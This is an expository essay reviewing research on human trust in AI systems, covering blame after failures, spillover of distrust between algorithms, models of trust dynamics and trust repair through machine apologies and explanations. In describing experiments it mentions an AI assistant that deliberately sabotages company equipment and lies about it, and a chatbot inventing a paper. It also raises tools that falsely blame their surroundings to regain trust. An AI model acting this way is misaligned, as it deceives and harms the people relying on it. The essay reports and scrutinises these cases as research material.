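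Sonar, a company that sells tools for checking code, surveyed more than 1,100 programmers who had used AI at work. According to @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026), 96% did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, yet only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. So at least 48% neither fully trusted the code nor always checked it. Some of them may have trusted it more than they admitted. Others may have lacked the time to check it, since 38% found AI-written code more work to review than code written by people.

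A person can distrust AI in general and still overtrust a particular answer. Someone may believe that a chatbot gets one answer in five wrong, yet accept five in a row because none of them looks wrong. General distrust gives little protection against accepting wrong answers, so researchers need to ask about trust in a particular tool for a particular task.

Researchers could ask people how often they think the tool is right and compare their estimates with its record. This would reveal more about trust than showing people wrong answers to see if they accept them, because someone who cannot recognise an error will accept it whether she trusts the tool or not. Researchers could also offer a check that takes almost no time, since a busy person may skip a slow one whatever she thinks of the tool. And they could give people a way to avoid using the tool, as the operators on Bainbridge's night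 shift had when managers were absent. For the benefit claimant, this might be a human caseworker with the same waiting time.

A hospital could try all of these with its radiologists by asking each one how many tumours the tool misses, offering a second reader for any scan, and letting them choose whether to use the tool on old scans with known outcomes. A radiologist who guesses too few misses, never asks for a second reading and always keeps the tool on probably overtrusts it. One who guesses correctly, often asks for a second reading and turns the tool off when she can has been relying on it reluctantly. The old scans would also show how well she reads without the tool, which she might need even though she would rather not use it.

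## When a system fails, how much trust is lost, and in whom?

If the hospital tells the patient that both its AI tool and its radiologist missed his tumour, he may trust either of them less. He may also lose trust in the hospital, in the tool's developer, or in every other hospital that uses AI, including some that have done nothing wrong.

### Do people separate AI from the companies that make it?

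Surveys find almost the same average trust in AI as in the companies that develop it. *User trust in AI and major tech companies in twelve countries* (Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 11,259 people who used AI in 2024. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 in AI in general, in companies that develop it and in "social media giants". The American averages were 3.42 for AI, 3.44 for its developers and 3.02 for social media companies. In all twelve countries, average trust in AI and in its developers differed by no more than 0.2 points, while social media companies scored at least 0.3 points below the developers. Google was an example in both company questions, so people may trust the same company more or less depending on which part of its business they have in mind.

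Average trust in AI and in its makers could match even if half the public trusted only AI and the other half trusted only its makers. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, using a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults. People who trusted the AI industry tended to trust AI technologies, with a correlation of 0.67. But trust in the industry was about as closely related to trust in governments (0.68), so some people may give high ratings to everything.

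A general habit of trusting can't be the whole explanation, because people who trusted the government more were more likely to want AI development slowed down, while people who trusted AI companies more were less likely to. So people seem to distinguish between the parties, even though their opinions of AI and of its makers are closely linked. Those opinions may also change together. Gallup (2026) found that young American adults had become more sceptical both of AI's overall impact and of how businesses use it.

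These surveys measure trust on an ordinary day. To find out who loses trust after a failure, researchers have to show people one.

### When the AI catches a person's mistake

*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* reports an experiment in which 157 people each played a student choosing courses with a human academic adviser. In three of the six versions, the student picked a course that the rules did not allow and the adviser failed to notice. Depending on the version, the adviser then found the problem in a rule book, an AI assistant found it when the adviser asked it to check, or an AI assistant monitoring the conversation flagged it unprompted. The other three versions used the same arrangements but had no mistake. Every student ended up with a valid schedule.

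When the adviser worked without AI, people who saw the mistake rated the adviser's trustworthiness at 63.9 out of 100, compared with 84.6 among people who saw no mistake. When the adviser asked the AI for help, the ratings were 67.3 and 83.3. The effect was strongest for expertise, but people who saw the mistake also gave lower ratings for integrity and benevolence, even though the adviser had been careless, not dishonest.

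People who watched the AI catch the mistake did not rate it detectably higher than people who saw it when there was no mistake to catch. They rated the adviser-AI team slightly lower on two of three questions.

A mistake may have hurt the adviser less when an AI was involved. On a seven-point scale, willingness to use the adviser again was 2.0 points lower after a mistake when there was no AI, 1.2 points lower when the adviser asked the AI, and 0.6 points lower when the AI was monitoring. But each version had fewer than 30 participants, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

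The AI was always right, but it gave no explanations and only pointed out a broken rule, so people may have given it no credit because it seemed no more impressive than a spell checker. The researchers inferred from the trust ratings that people held the adviser responsible, but they did not ask about responsibility. Still, if a hospital publishes how often its tool catches radiologists' mistakes, patients might trust the radiologists less and the tool no more, even though the hospital's readings have become more accurate.

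### The moral crumple zone

In that experiment the human had made a mistake. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish was worried about people who take the blame when the fault lies mostly in the system. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she used the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who had limited control over an automated system but is held responsible when it fails. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human.

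In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her more than five seconds before the crash but never identified her as a pedestrian. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of drivers. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company but charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

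The case suggests that one human error can draw attention away from several errors by an organisation. It does not show that people blame the innocent, because the driver was at fault.

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues had participants read about cars that killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control, with one driving and the other able to step in. When only one of them made an error, for example by swerving when the other had been steering safely, participants mostly blamed whichever had erred. When the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

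The missed tumour is a case of the second kind, since both the tool and the radiologist missed it. If people react as they did to the cars, they will blame her more than the tool. But if she had marked the tumour and the tool had deleted her mark, they would probably blame the tool.

The experiments on shared control support a limited version of Elish's claim. People do not seem to blame a human who did nothing wrong, but they blame the machine less when a human has made an error. This matters in practice because a person whose job is to watch a reliable machine will eventually fail to watch it, as Bainbridge explained about plant operators. A company can therefore expect to find a human error in many of its accidents.

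Experiments on machines that act alone have mixed results. In one by Hong, described in *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025), 248 people consistently blamed a self-driving car more than they blamed a human driver for a similar accident, and more so when the victim died. In another by Stuart and Kneer, described in the same paper, 513 people read about decisions that put others at risk. When harm followed, they blamed an AI less than they blamed a human or a corporation. Stuart and Kneer's explanation is that people who hear about a bad outcome look for somebody who can properly be held responsible, such as the human who created the AI. Other experiments found that people blamed service robots less than they blamed the firms that used them.

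These results might be easier to reconcile if each study had offered people the same parties to blame. People asked to compare a car with a driver can't blame a company, but many do when a survey gives them that option. ContentGrip's *Public trust in AI rises as media sentiment turns more sceptical* reports a survey by the media-analysis firm CARMA in which the public most often held AI companies and developers responsible for harm from AI (33%), and least often governments and regulators (10%). But that question was about AI in general, and a story about a particular accident usually includes a specific driver or radiologist whom people could blame.

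### Officials who follow or overrule an algorithm

Some legal scholars fear the opposite of the moral crumple zone, that officials will blame software for their own decisions. A judge who releases a defendant because a risk score was low can point to the score if the defendant commits a crime, but a judge who releases one despite a high score has no such excuse. Judges worried about blame would follow the score even when they doubt it.

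Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested whether the public assigns blame this way. Respondents read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian. Some read that the judge had decided alone. Others read that the judge had either followed a recommendation of probation or overruled a recommendation of prison from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. Respondents rated how much they blamed each party. The study used two samples of American adults, with 923 and 1,842 people.

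People blamed a judge more for following the algorithm (by 9% of the scale) or overruling it (by 6%) than for deciding alone. Advice from a probation officer had much the same effect. When the algorithm had recommended probation, people put some blame on it too, but they didn't blame the judge any less.

These differences are small and had no effect on whether people would vote for the judge. In a second experiment with a new sample, Ozer and colleagues found no significant difference in blame between judges who had an algorithm's advice and judges who decided alone. Together, the results suggest that an algorithm's advice makes little difference to how much people blame the judge.

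The second experiment also suggested why the average hardly changes. People who generally trust experts blamed the judge more for overruling the algorithm, while people who distrust experts blamed the judge less. Some respondents also blamed the judge more for agreeing with the algorithm, because they thought the judge had stopped exercising any judgement.

Ozer and colleagues cite a study by Albright of bail decisions in Kentucky, where a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in marginal cases. Albright thinks judges expect part of the blame to fall on the recommendation if things go wrong. They may be mistaken about the public, or they may be thinking of others, such as journalists or an appeal court, whose reactions the experiment did not measure. They may also have found the recommendation persuasive.

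The radiologist has a similar choice every time the tool disagrees with her. If patients are like these respondents, they will blame her about as much for following a wrong answer as for overruling a right one. She therefore gains nothing by deferring to the tool for fear of blame, though her hospital's lawyers might disagree.

### From one failure to other systems

*Spillover* is the spread of lost trust from the failed system to other systems or organisations. It starts with a loss of trust in the system itself, which is often greater for a machine than for a person. In earlier experiments, people relied less on both human and algorithmic advisers after watching them make a mistake, but their reliance on the algorithm fell further, unless they thought it could learn.

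Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, asked whether the suspicion then extends to other algorithms. They ran 13 studies with 3,724 participants in total. In one, people read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision and half that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely it was that another algorithm, or another person, would make wrong calculations for the state of Kentucky. Several of the other studies followed the same plan:

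| What people read about | Participants | Would another algorithm fail? | Would another person fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability care hours | 205 | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Social security payments (nationally representative sample) | 300 | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| False accusations of benefit fraud (people with a technology background) | 202 | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Unemployment benefits | 502 | 5.44 | 4.77 |
| Unemployment benefits, with nothing said about how alike the systems or people are | 403, shared with the next row | 5.28 | 4.39 |
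| Unemployment benefits, after being told that the systems or people differ widely | | 4.64 | 4.45 |
| Disability benefits, with the algorithm or person making the final decision | 304, shared with the next row | 5.39 | 4.60 |
| Disability benefits, with an algorithm assisting a person who makes the final decision | | 4.30 | |

The gap between algorithms and people is usually between half a point and a point. Longoni and colleagues attribute it to people seeing algorithms as more similar to one another than humans are. In the study with 502 participants, people rated algorithms' similarity to one another at 5.60 out of 7 and humans' at 4.46, and this difference statistically accounted for most of the gap. Knowing more about AI had no detectable effect on the gap.

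The AI and human ratings did not differ significantly after people read that different contractors had trained the states' algorithms and that the algorithms had little in common, or when a person would make the final decision with an algorithm's help. The gap also disappeared among participants who were relatively comfortable with new technology.

The table includes no group that read about a success or read no case at all, so part of the gap could come from an existing belief that algorithms make more mistakes than people do. Longoni and colleagues reply that a general dislike of algorithms would have survived the information about contractors. That is a fair reply, but the information may also have given people a good reason to expect different results from a different system.

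Generalising from one system's failure to others is reasonable if the systems are alike. Longoni and colleagues think government systems mostly are not, since agencies build their own or hire different contractors. Generalising is more reasonable for chatbots, because many companies' products run on the same few language models and a fault in one may well turn up in another. Patients at one hospital would be right to worry about a tumour missed at another if both hospitals used the same scan-reading tool. If the tools were different, patients would need to know whether the developers had trained them on similar scans.

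The experiment with the academic adviser also makes the result on human oversight look less reassuring. Putting a person in charge may keep people from distrusting one algorithm because another failed, but they can then lose trust in that person when the next algorithm fails.

Spillover could keep people from services they need. In three of the studies, participants rated how likely they would be to apply for a benefit or service, on a scale where 7 meant unlikely. For disability benefits, people who had read about an algorithm's failure averaged 3.15, compared with 2.63 for those who had read about a person's. For help to poor families, the averages were 3.97 and 2.93. A claimant who needs the money can't take her claim elsewhere, but she may be a little less likely to claim at all after an algorithm fails than after a person does. Participants were answering hypothetically, and real need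 might change their answers.

The pattern may differ for companies. Longoni and colleagues cite research by Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi in which people reacted less negatively to a brand when an algorithm, rather than a person, caused the harm. People might therefore forgive the company whose algorithm failed but become warier of other companies' algorithms. If so, a careless company's mistake could also harm its competitors.

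### When the failure looks deliberate

The failures in those studies were mostly errors of calculation. Manoli and colleagues studied spillover from deliberate harm. In their first experiment, 720 Americans read about an assistant, either a chatbot or a human, at a workplace with an important deadline. Some read that the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software onto company equipment and used the damage as an excuse for falling behind, and that its co-workers got into trouble for poor performance. Others read that it downloaded ordinary software and did its job.

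After the sabotage, people thought both the assistant and its whole group were more likely to act immorally, less likely to act morally, and less deserving of moral concern. This happened whether the assistant was a chatbot or a human, with no significant difference in how much the effect spread to the group.

The second experiment, with 684 people, gave the assistant a name, Ezal, and described it only as an AI or a human. The groups were now all AIs and all humans. The sabotage lowered people's opinion of AIs in general but not of humans, even though they judged the AI saboteur less harshly than the human one.

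Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, and suggest that it arises because people see AIs as more alike. Another possible reason is that most people have met thousands of humans but know far fewer AIs, so a single bad case can reasonably change their opinion of AIs as a group by more. In the first experiment, few participants would have known many personal assistants, human or AI, which might be why the results were the same for both. The researchers also changed the name and the breadth of the group between the experiments, so it is hard to tell which change made the difference.

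These ratings concern morality and not trust, though somebody who expects chatbots to sabotage their employer presumably trusts them less.

In a third set of experiments, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*) compared AI and human errors in four contexts and found that people generalised more from the AI errors. They attribute this to a different mechanism, a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes. That belief alone explains why people expect the same system to fail again. Unless people hold it about AI in general, it doesn't explain why they also suspect other systems, and that broader belief is close to Longoni and colleagues' idea that people think all AI systems are alike.

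The two explanations suggest different remedies. If people think AI systems are all alike, a hospital could explain how its tool differs from the one that failed. If they think AI can't learn, the hospital could explain what the developer changed after the last error. The first remedy would be misleading if the tools were similar, and the second if the developer had changed nothing.

### Why trust falls faster than it rises

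A simple model shows how one failure can undo many successes. The numbers are illustrative, not measured. Let trust *T* run from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Each success closes 5% of the gap to full trust, so *T* becomes *T* + 0.05(1 − *T*). Each failure removes 30% of current trust, so *T* becomes 0.7*T*.

Suppose the radiologist's trust in her tool is 0.80. One failure lowers it to 0.56. The next success closes 5% of a gap of 0.44, which adds only 0.022, and later successes add less and less. After 15 successes she is still just below 0.80, and after 16 she is just above it. The higher her trust was before the failure, the longer the way back:

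| Trust before the failure | Trust after it | Successes needed to return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.35 | 6 |
| 0.80 | 0.56 | 16 |
| 0.90 | 0.63 | 26 |
| 0.95 | 0.67 | 38 |

Part of this comes from assuming that failures have the larger effect, and part comes from the ceiling on trust, because someone who already trusts a system a lot has more trust to lose than to gain. Even if a failure removed only 5% of her present trust, and a success still closed 5% of the gap to full trust, she would fall from 0.80 to 0.76 and need four successes to return.

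A reasonable person can react this way. Suppose the radiologist thinks the tool is equally likely to be right 99% or 90% of the time. A failure is ten times as likely if the tool is right 90% of the time (10% against 1%), whereas a success is only 1.1 times as likely if it is right 99% of the time (99% against 90%). After one failure, she would need 25 successes in a row before she again thought the 99% figure at least as likely as the 90% one. Failures of a good system are rare, so each carries more information than a success.

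Measured trust broadly follows the simple model. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human–Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2021) used data from 39 people who worked with four drones in a simulated surveillance mission. Trust at any moment depended heavily on trust just before, and failures affected it more than successes did. But trust also became more stable as people gained experience, whereas the simple model takes away 30% for a failure on the thousandth use just as it does on the first.

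Trust also varied a good deal from person to person. Guo and Yang found that some people's trust settled as the evidence came in, some people's trust kept rising and falling, and some people trusted the drones little throughout. A curve fitted to the average would not describe any of these groups very well.

Guo and Yang's own model fits better because it keeps a running count. Roughly, trust is the share of successes in everything a person has seen, except that a failure can count for more than one. If a failure counts for three, a radiologist with 8 successes and 2 failure points on her count has a trust of 0.80, and one more failure lowers it to 8/13, or about 0.62. A radiologist with 80 successes and 20 failure points also has a trust of 0.80, but one more failure lowers it only to 80/103, or about 0.78. A long record therefore makes the drop smaller, but it doesn't speed up recovery,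 since either radiologist would need 12 more successes to reach 0.80 again.

The experiment by Warren and colleagues, in which people judged a single chatbot answer, fits the running count better than the first model. Trust fell almost three times as much after a wrong answer as it rose after a right one. In the first model, the ratio would be that small only for someone whose trust was already down to about a third. After just one answer, participants had almost no record to go on, so either result could change their trust a lot. Later right answers would probably have raised it less than the first did.

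As another rough check, when no AI was involved, trust was 24% lower among people who saw the adviser's mistake than among people who didn't. That is not far from the 30% in the first model, though the 24% compares different people, concerns a human and includes the adviser's own correction.

Neither model accounts for the kind of failure. Most people would presumably lose more than 30% of their trust in a developer that had concealed a fault. A strange error may also reduce trust more than a natural one, as it did for the parenting chatbot in *Human Learning about AI*. Both models also leave out what the developer or the hospital says afterwards, such as an apology, an explanation or a promise.

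Both models allow a prediction about calibration. Suppose the tool is right on 90 scans in 100 and the radiologist learns of every error. Her trust will average 0.60 in the first model and settle near 0.75 in the second. If a trust of 0.90 would match the tool's accuracy, she undertrusts it in both. In practice, however, she seldom learns of the tool's misses. If she hears about only one error in ten and counts the other nine as successes, the tool will seem right to her 99 times in 100. Her trust will then be about 0.94 in the first model and 0.97 in the second, and she will overtrust the tool.

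## Do apologies, explanations and promises from a machine restore trust?

After a mistake, a robot that apologises or explains itself regains slightly more trust than one that stays silent. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert pooled 22 experiments, with 3,763 participants, that compared robots giving some message after a failure with robots giving none. Apologies and explanations worked best. The overall effect was statistically significant, but Esterwood called it "so small that it's not practically meaningful" (Hindi, 2025, *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*).

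In the simple model, one failure lowers the radiologist's trust in her tool from 0.80 to 0.56. If an apology restored a tenth of that loss, her trust would rise by 0.024, about as much as it would after the tool's next correct answer. The tenth is only my guess at what a small effect might be.

A small average effect can also arise when a message helps in some situations and has no effect or does harm in others. In *Having The Right Attitude*, Esterwood and Robert (2022) counted three earlier studies in which a robot's apology repaired trust and three in which it did not.

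### How the experiments work

In most of these experiments, participants work with a machine that does its job well until it makes a mistake that the researchers have arranged. The machine then delivers a message or stays silent, and participants rate how much they trust it. Kim, Cha and Jo (2026) plan a typical example in *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust*. People will do a task with a robot in an online warehouse simulator, and the robot will make a minor or a serious error and then apologise plainly or with a joke. The researchers expect the joke to help after a minor error, and to lose its advantage or even backfire after a serious one.

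Researchers mostly choose from five messages. If the scan-reading tool could deliver them, they might look like this:

| Message | What it does | What the tool might display |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | Accepts responsibility and expresses regret | "I'm sorry that I missed the tumour." |
| Denial | Rejects responsibility, often by naming another cause | "I marked the tumour. Somebody deleted the mark." |
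| Explanation | Gives the cause of the mistake | "I make more errors on images from this scanner." |
| Promise | Commits to doing better | "I will find the next one." |
| Compensation | Offers something to make up for the harm | "I have moved this patient to the front of the queue." |

"Repair" can mean raising trust more than silence does, or returning it to its level before the failure. Suppose participants rate their trust at 6 out of 7 before a mistake and 4 after it. Those who hear nothing recover to 4.2 as the robot goes on working, and those who hear an apology recover to 4.6. The apology worked better than silence, but trust is still 1.4 points below where it started. Pak and Rovira (2023), in *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies*, point out that most studies measure trust only after the message. Such studies can show which messages work better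 than others, but not whether any of them returned trust to its original level.

### Apology and denial between people

The comparison of apologies with denials comes from research on people. Kim and colleagues asked 200 students on business courses to imagine that they were hiring a senior tax accountant. Each watched a video of a job interview in which the recruiter confronted the applicant with her former employer's allegation that she had filed a tax return understating a client's income. In some versions she had not known the tax rules well enough, a competence failure, and in others she had done it on purpose, an integrity failure. The applicant then either admitted it, apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

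An apology confirms guilt but also signals that the person means to do better. People excuse one poor performance more readily than one dishonest act, so Kim and colleagues expected an apology to work better after a competence failure and a denial to work better after an integrity failure.

The students' judgements of the applicant's integrity followed this pattern, as did their readiness to hire her and give her responsibility. Their ratings of her competence and their willingness to take the risk of depending on her did not. That last measure is the closest of the five to trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, so the evidence for the rule (apologise for incompetence, deny dishonesty) is weaker than its fame suggests.

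In a second experiment, participants also learned whether the applicant was guilty. Apologising had been better for her if she was guilty, and denying the offence had been better if she was innocent. Kim and colleagues had reasoned that a false denial is a lie on top of the original offence.

*The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025) reports that denials repaired trust in a robot, as did justifying the mistake and promising to do better. The result for denial is unexpected because people can often check a machine's denial against evidence. The students had only hearsay to go on, whereas participants in a robot experiment have usually just watched the robot make a mistake, and hospitals keep logs.

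Studies of robots also have conflicting results on which response suits which kind of failure. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, cite some studies in which apologies worked better after failures of ability and denials worked better after failures of integrity, and one that found the opposite.

### A mistake or a decision

Kox and colleagues asked whether it matters if a machine's partner is harmed through an error or a deliberate choice. They had 44 students, most of them Dutch, carry out two missions in a military video game. A guide, either a soldier or a four-legged robot, led the way and warned of hidden explosives. The guide's first instruction led the student safely past one. After its second, an explosion a few metres ahead startled the student but did no harm.

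The guide then explained what had happened. In one mission it said that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive, and in the other that it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Both times it acknowledged having exposed the student to danger. Students rated the guide from 1 to 5 at three points in each mission:

| Explanation | Quality | After a success | After the explosion | After the explanation |
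|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

When the guide blamed its sensor, the students regained almost all of their lost belief in its goodwill and honesty, and about a third of their lost belief in its ability. When it said it had chosen speed over their safety, they thought it somewhat more able than they had just after the explosion, but no more honest and even less benevolent.

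Every student heard an explanation, so the experiment cannot show how much trust would have recovered without one, just from continuing the mission with no further explosions. The evidence for a difference between the two explanations is stronger, because the missions were otherwise alike.

The students reacted to the soldier and the robot in much the same way. This is weak evidence that people forgive machines as they forgive people, because each version had only 22 students and both guides were game characters controlled by an experimenter at another computer. Some students told the researchers that the sensor had failed, not the guide, even when the guide was a robot and the sensor was part of it. An explanation can apparently restore trust in a machine by shifting the blame to one of its components.

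A hospital could face the same contrast. If the tool missed a tumour because the image was blurred, that is an error, and explaining it might restore a good deal of trust. But suppose the hospital had set the tool to ignore doubtful shadows so that its radiologists could get through more scans. If the tool's message disclosed this, the patient would rightly think worse of the hospital. The message would have failed to repair trust, but he would have learned something true about the hospital's priorities. Kox and colleagues make a similar point, that a fall in trust can be a sensible response when the aim is to calibrate trust.

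### Saying sorry again

A single apology may have some effect, but many systems fail repeatedly. In *Three Strikes and you are out!*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) had people work with a robot that kept making mistakes and responded with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. The study had 240 participants and the robot made three mistakes, according to a University of Michigan School of Information news release, *Robot* (2023).

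No message fully restored the robot's trustworthiness. Apologies, explanations and promises worked equally well, and all three restored people's belief in the robot's benevolence but not in its ability or integrity. Denials worked worst throughout. This may be because a robot can show good intentions through what it says but has to perform well to show skill.

Robert took the result to support the adage in the title and suggested that there may be a limit beyond which nobody can fully restore trust. The experiment shows only that four kinds of message were not enough to do so while the robot was still making mistakes. *When Robots Say No* (2025) suggests that trust may not have had time to recover before the next failure. A robot that makes three mistakes in one short task is also not very reliable, so participants who trusted it less afterwards may have judged its reliability more accurately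 than they did at the start.

Esterwood concluded that a robot should master a new task before anyone uses messages to win back trust in it. Visible improvement seems to work better than words. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* cites a study in which trust in robots rose above its original level once they had demonstrably improved.

Promises can also reduce trust if the robot breaks them. In *Robot Broken Promise?*, Nesset, Romeo and colleagues (2023) ran an online study with a robot whose words and gestures repeatedly failed to match, as if it had said "left" while pointing right. Some participants heard a general apology, and others heard apologies with a warning or a promise added. Trust fell significantly when the robot broke a promise, compared with when it gave only the general apology.

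A promise not to fail again is almost certain to be false if the system's error rate stays the same. If the scan-reading tool errs on one scan in ten, its chance of reading the next 50 without an error is about 1 in 200. The radiologist seldom learns about misses, so she might not notice the broken promise, and it would then raise her trust for no good reason. But the tool could keep a promise to flag every image from an old scanner, and she could check whether it had.

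### What the explanation says

Explanations did well in the pooled experiments, but researchers disagree about what a good explanation contains. *When Robots Say No* describes earlier work in which a robot's most effective explanation was to blame something outside itself, and its least effective was to admit a lapse of integrity. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, describe other work in which a machine that accepted the fault, for example by naming an internal part that had failed, kept more trust than one that shifted the blame. They also cite Kim and Song, who found that humanlike systems regained more trust by blaming themselves and machinelike ones by blaming their surroundings, which may reconcile the two results.

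Whichever is right, these findings concern what people accept, and people may accept a false explanation. If a developer learned from them that blaming the scanner restores trust best, it would be tempted to have its tool blame the scanner every time.

Pak and Rovira think the results look inconsistent partly because researchers have ignored the person receiving the message. They treat trust repair as persuasion and apply a standard psychological theory of how people change their minds. If a message contains real information about the cause of the failure, and the person has the time, ability and motivation to think it through, it persuades by its content. They expect trust regained this way to last, and to grow stronger when the system repeats the message. If a message offers only regret, or the person is too busy to think, she may accept it without examining it. They expect trust regained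 this way to fade quickly, and each repetition to have less effect.

Their example of an exception is a self-driving car that swerves around a pothole and apologises without saying why. A passenger who saw the pothole can work out why it swerved, so a bare apology works as well as a detailed one.

On this theory, a radiologist who has four minutes per scan will get little from even a careful explanation, but might get more from it at the end of her shift. However, Pak and Rovira mostly used the theory to reinterpret existing results, and it is hard to refute because they can say that people were not paying attention if an explanation fails. The robot that made three mistakes is harder for them to explain, because explanations should have restored more trust than apologies as the mistakes accumulated, and they did not. Pak and Rovira could reply that those explanations contained little information.

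A chatbot can vary the wording of an apology much more than a warehouse robot can. Ashktorab and colleagues showed 162 people three stories in which Alice notices a chatbot's mistake. The chatbot steers her towards nursing or teaching when she is interested in engineering, invents a research paper, or gets the time of a booking wrong. For each story, participants chose between pairs of apologies. Some apologies were a bare "I'm sorry", some explained the cause of the mistake, and some expressed sympathy for the trouble caused. The chatbot's correction was the same each time.

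People generally preferred explanations, but they leaned towards expressions of sympathy after the biased career advice and had no clear preference after the invented paper. The explanation for the invented paper was that the chatbot produces answers from patterns in its training data without checking them. This is frank, but it also gives Alice good reason to expect more invented papers, which might be why people didn't clearly prefer it.

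Participants chose which apology they preferred for somebody else, and they could not choose for the chatbot to say nothing, so these preferences don't show that any of the apologies restored trust. On a separate question that came closer to measuring this, people were more willing to trust a chatbot's next answer after the wrong booking time than after the biased advice or the invented paper, although their ratings of how serious the three mistakes were did not differ significantly.

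Most participants did not think the chatbot could be sorry. When asked how far chatbots control or are responsible for what they do, about 39% described them as programs that only do what their code tells them, and 31% pointed to the people who make and use them. Participants still had preferences about how the chatbot should apologise, so people can evidently prefer a sympathetic message to a curt one while believing that the machine feels no sympathy.

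### Correcting the mistake and making up for it

A chatbot can also correct its own earlier mistake. In the experiment in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, 120 people chatted for about 15 minutes with a friendly chatbot called Drew, which told them something false about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, participants learned the truth from a web page, an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or Drew itself.

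All three corrections were about equally effective at changing people's beliefs. But people rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when Drew made the correction, 4.79 when Dr. Kerry did and 4.76 when the web page did. The gap in ratings of Drew's expertise was similar. Some participants took the correction as a sign of honesty, and one said they had not lost any trust in Drew.

Participants rated the chatbot, Drew, more favorably when it corrected itself than when something else corrected it. The paper also concludes that self-correction repairs an error without damaging credibility, but the comparison doesn't quite support that, because participants rated Drew only at the end and nobody talked to a version that made no mistake. The researchers also scripted the correction, whereas a real chatbot would have to discover that it was wrong. A chatbot that reliably catches and corrects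 its own errors deserves some extra trust, but a developer could get the same ratings with one that corrects its trivial errors and misses its serious ones.

People who felt more connected to Drew changed their minds more, but only when the correction came from Drew itself. The paper recommends building rapport so that corrections work better. But Yazan and colleagues found that a friendly manner also makes people readier to accept a chatbot's wrong answers, so rapport may have made the false claim more convincing in the first place.

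*A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025) compares compensation with an apology, a denial, an explanation and silence, in an online task where a robot repeatedly let people down by either performing badly or behaving immorally. Compensation worked best. It raised trust and people's willingness to work with the robot again, and it made them less uncomfortable. Immoral behaviour damaged moral trust and willingness to collaborate again more than poor performance did.

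This conflicts with research that Ashktorab and colleagues cite, in which an apology with an acknowledgement and an explanation produced more trust than compensation alone, though compensation may have left people more satisfied at the time. Both results could hold, since that research combined the apology with an explanation, while the robot gave its messages one at a time. A robot in an online task can also make up for nearly everything the participant lost. A patient whose cancer went untreated for a year cannot get the year back, and any compensation will come from the hospital or the developer, not from the tool.

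In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration*, Klein, Wurm and colleagues (2026) had people build LEGO cars with instructions from a chat assistant based on a large language model. People trusted the assistant significantly more when it communicated its mistakes than when it made no attempt at repair, and communicating them early tended to work better than doing so late. The mistakes had physical consequences, unlike a wrong answer on a screen, but the stakes were low.

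If the tool flags a scan as uncertain before the radiologist signs the report, she can look again, so the message is useful whatever it does to her trust. If the tool only apologises a year later, all she can do by then is write to the patient.

### Ratings and behaviour

Nearly all of these results are ratings, which do not always match what people do. *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* measured trust in a robot both by how people behaved towards it in a game and by questionnaire. People trusted the robot more in the game when it had a modern synthetic voice than when it had its standard robotic one, but said the opposite in the questionnaire. An apology might likewise have opposite effects on ratings and behaviour.

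How much an explanation seems to matter can also depend on which rating is used. The students in the military game liked the guide much less when it had put them at risk on purpose, but they were not significantly less willing to take it on another mission.

A few researchers have watched what people do. In the simulated emergency described in *When Robots Say No*, the number of people who followed a robot out of a building depended on when the robot had delivered its repair message. Even in a simulation, following a robot out of a building is much closer to being vulnerable to it than ticking a box on a questionnaire is.

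Short sessions are a more serious problem for the practical question. The military missions took about 12 minutes each and the conversation with Drew about 15. If Pak and Rovira are right that the effect of a bare apology fades quickly, such experiments will overstate it because they end too soon. The overstatement could be greater for chatbots, which apologise constantly, as Ashktorab and colleagues note, so their users may have learned to ignore apologies long before a mistake that matters.

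The low stakes could have skewed the results either way. A patient with a missed tumour has far more reason than a student playing a video game to find an apology inadequate, but also more reason to read an explanation closely, which might make a good one more effective than it was in the laboratory. Most participants also worked directly with the machine, as a radiologist does. The patient never sees the tool's messages, so an apology on the radiologist's screen would do nothing to restore his trust.

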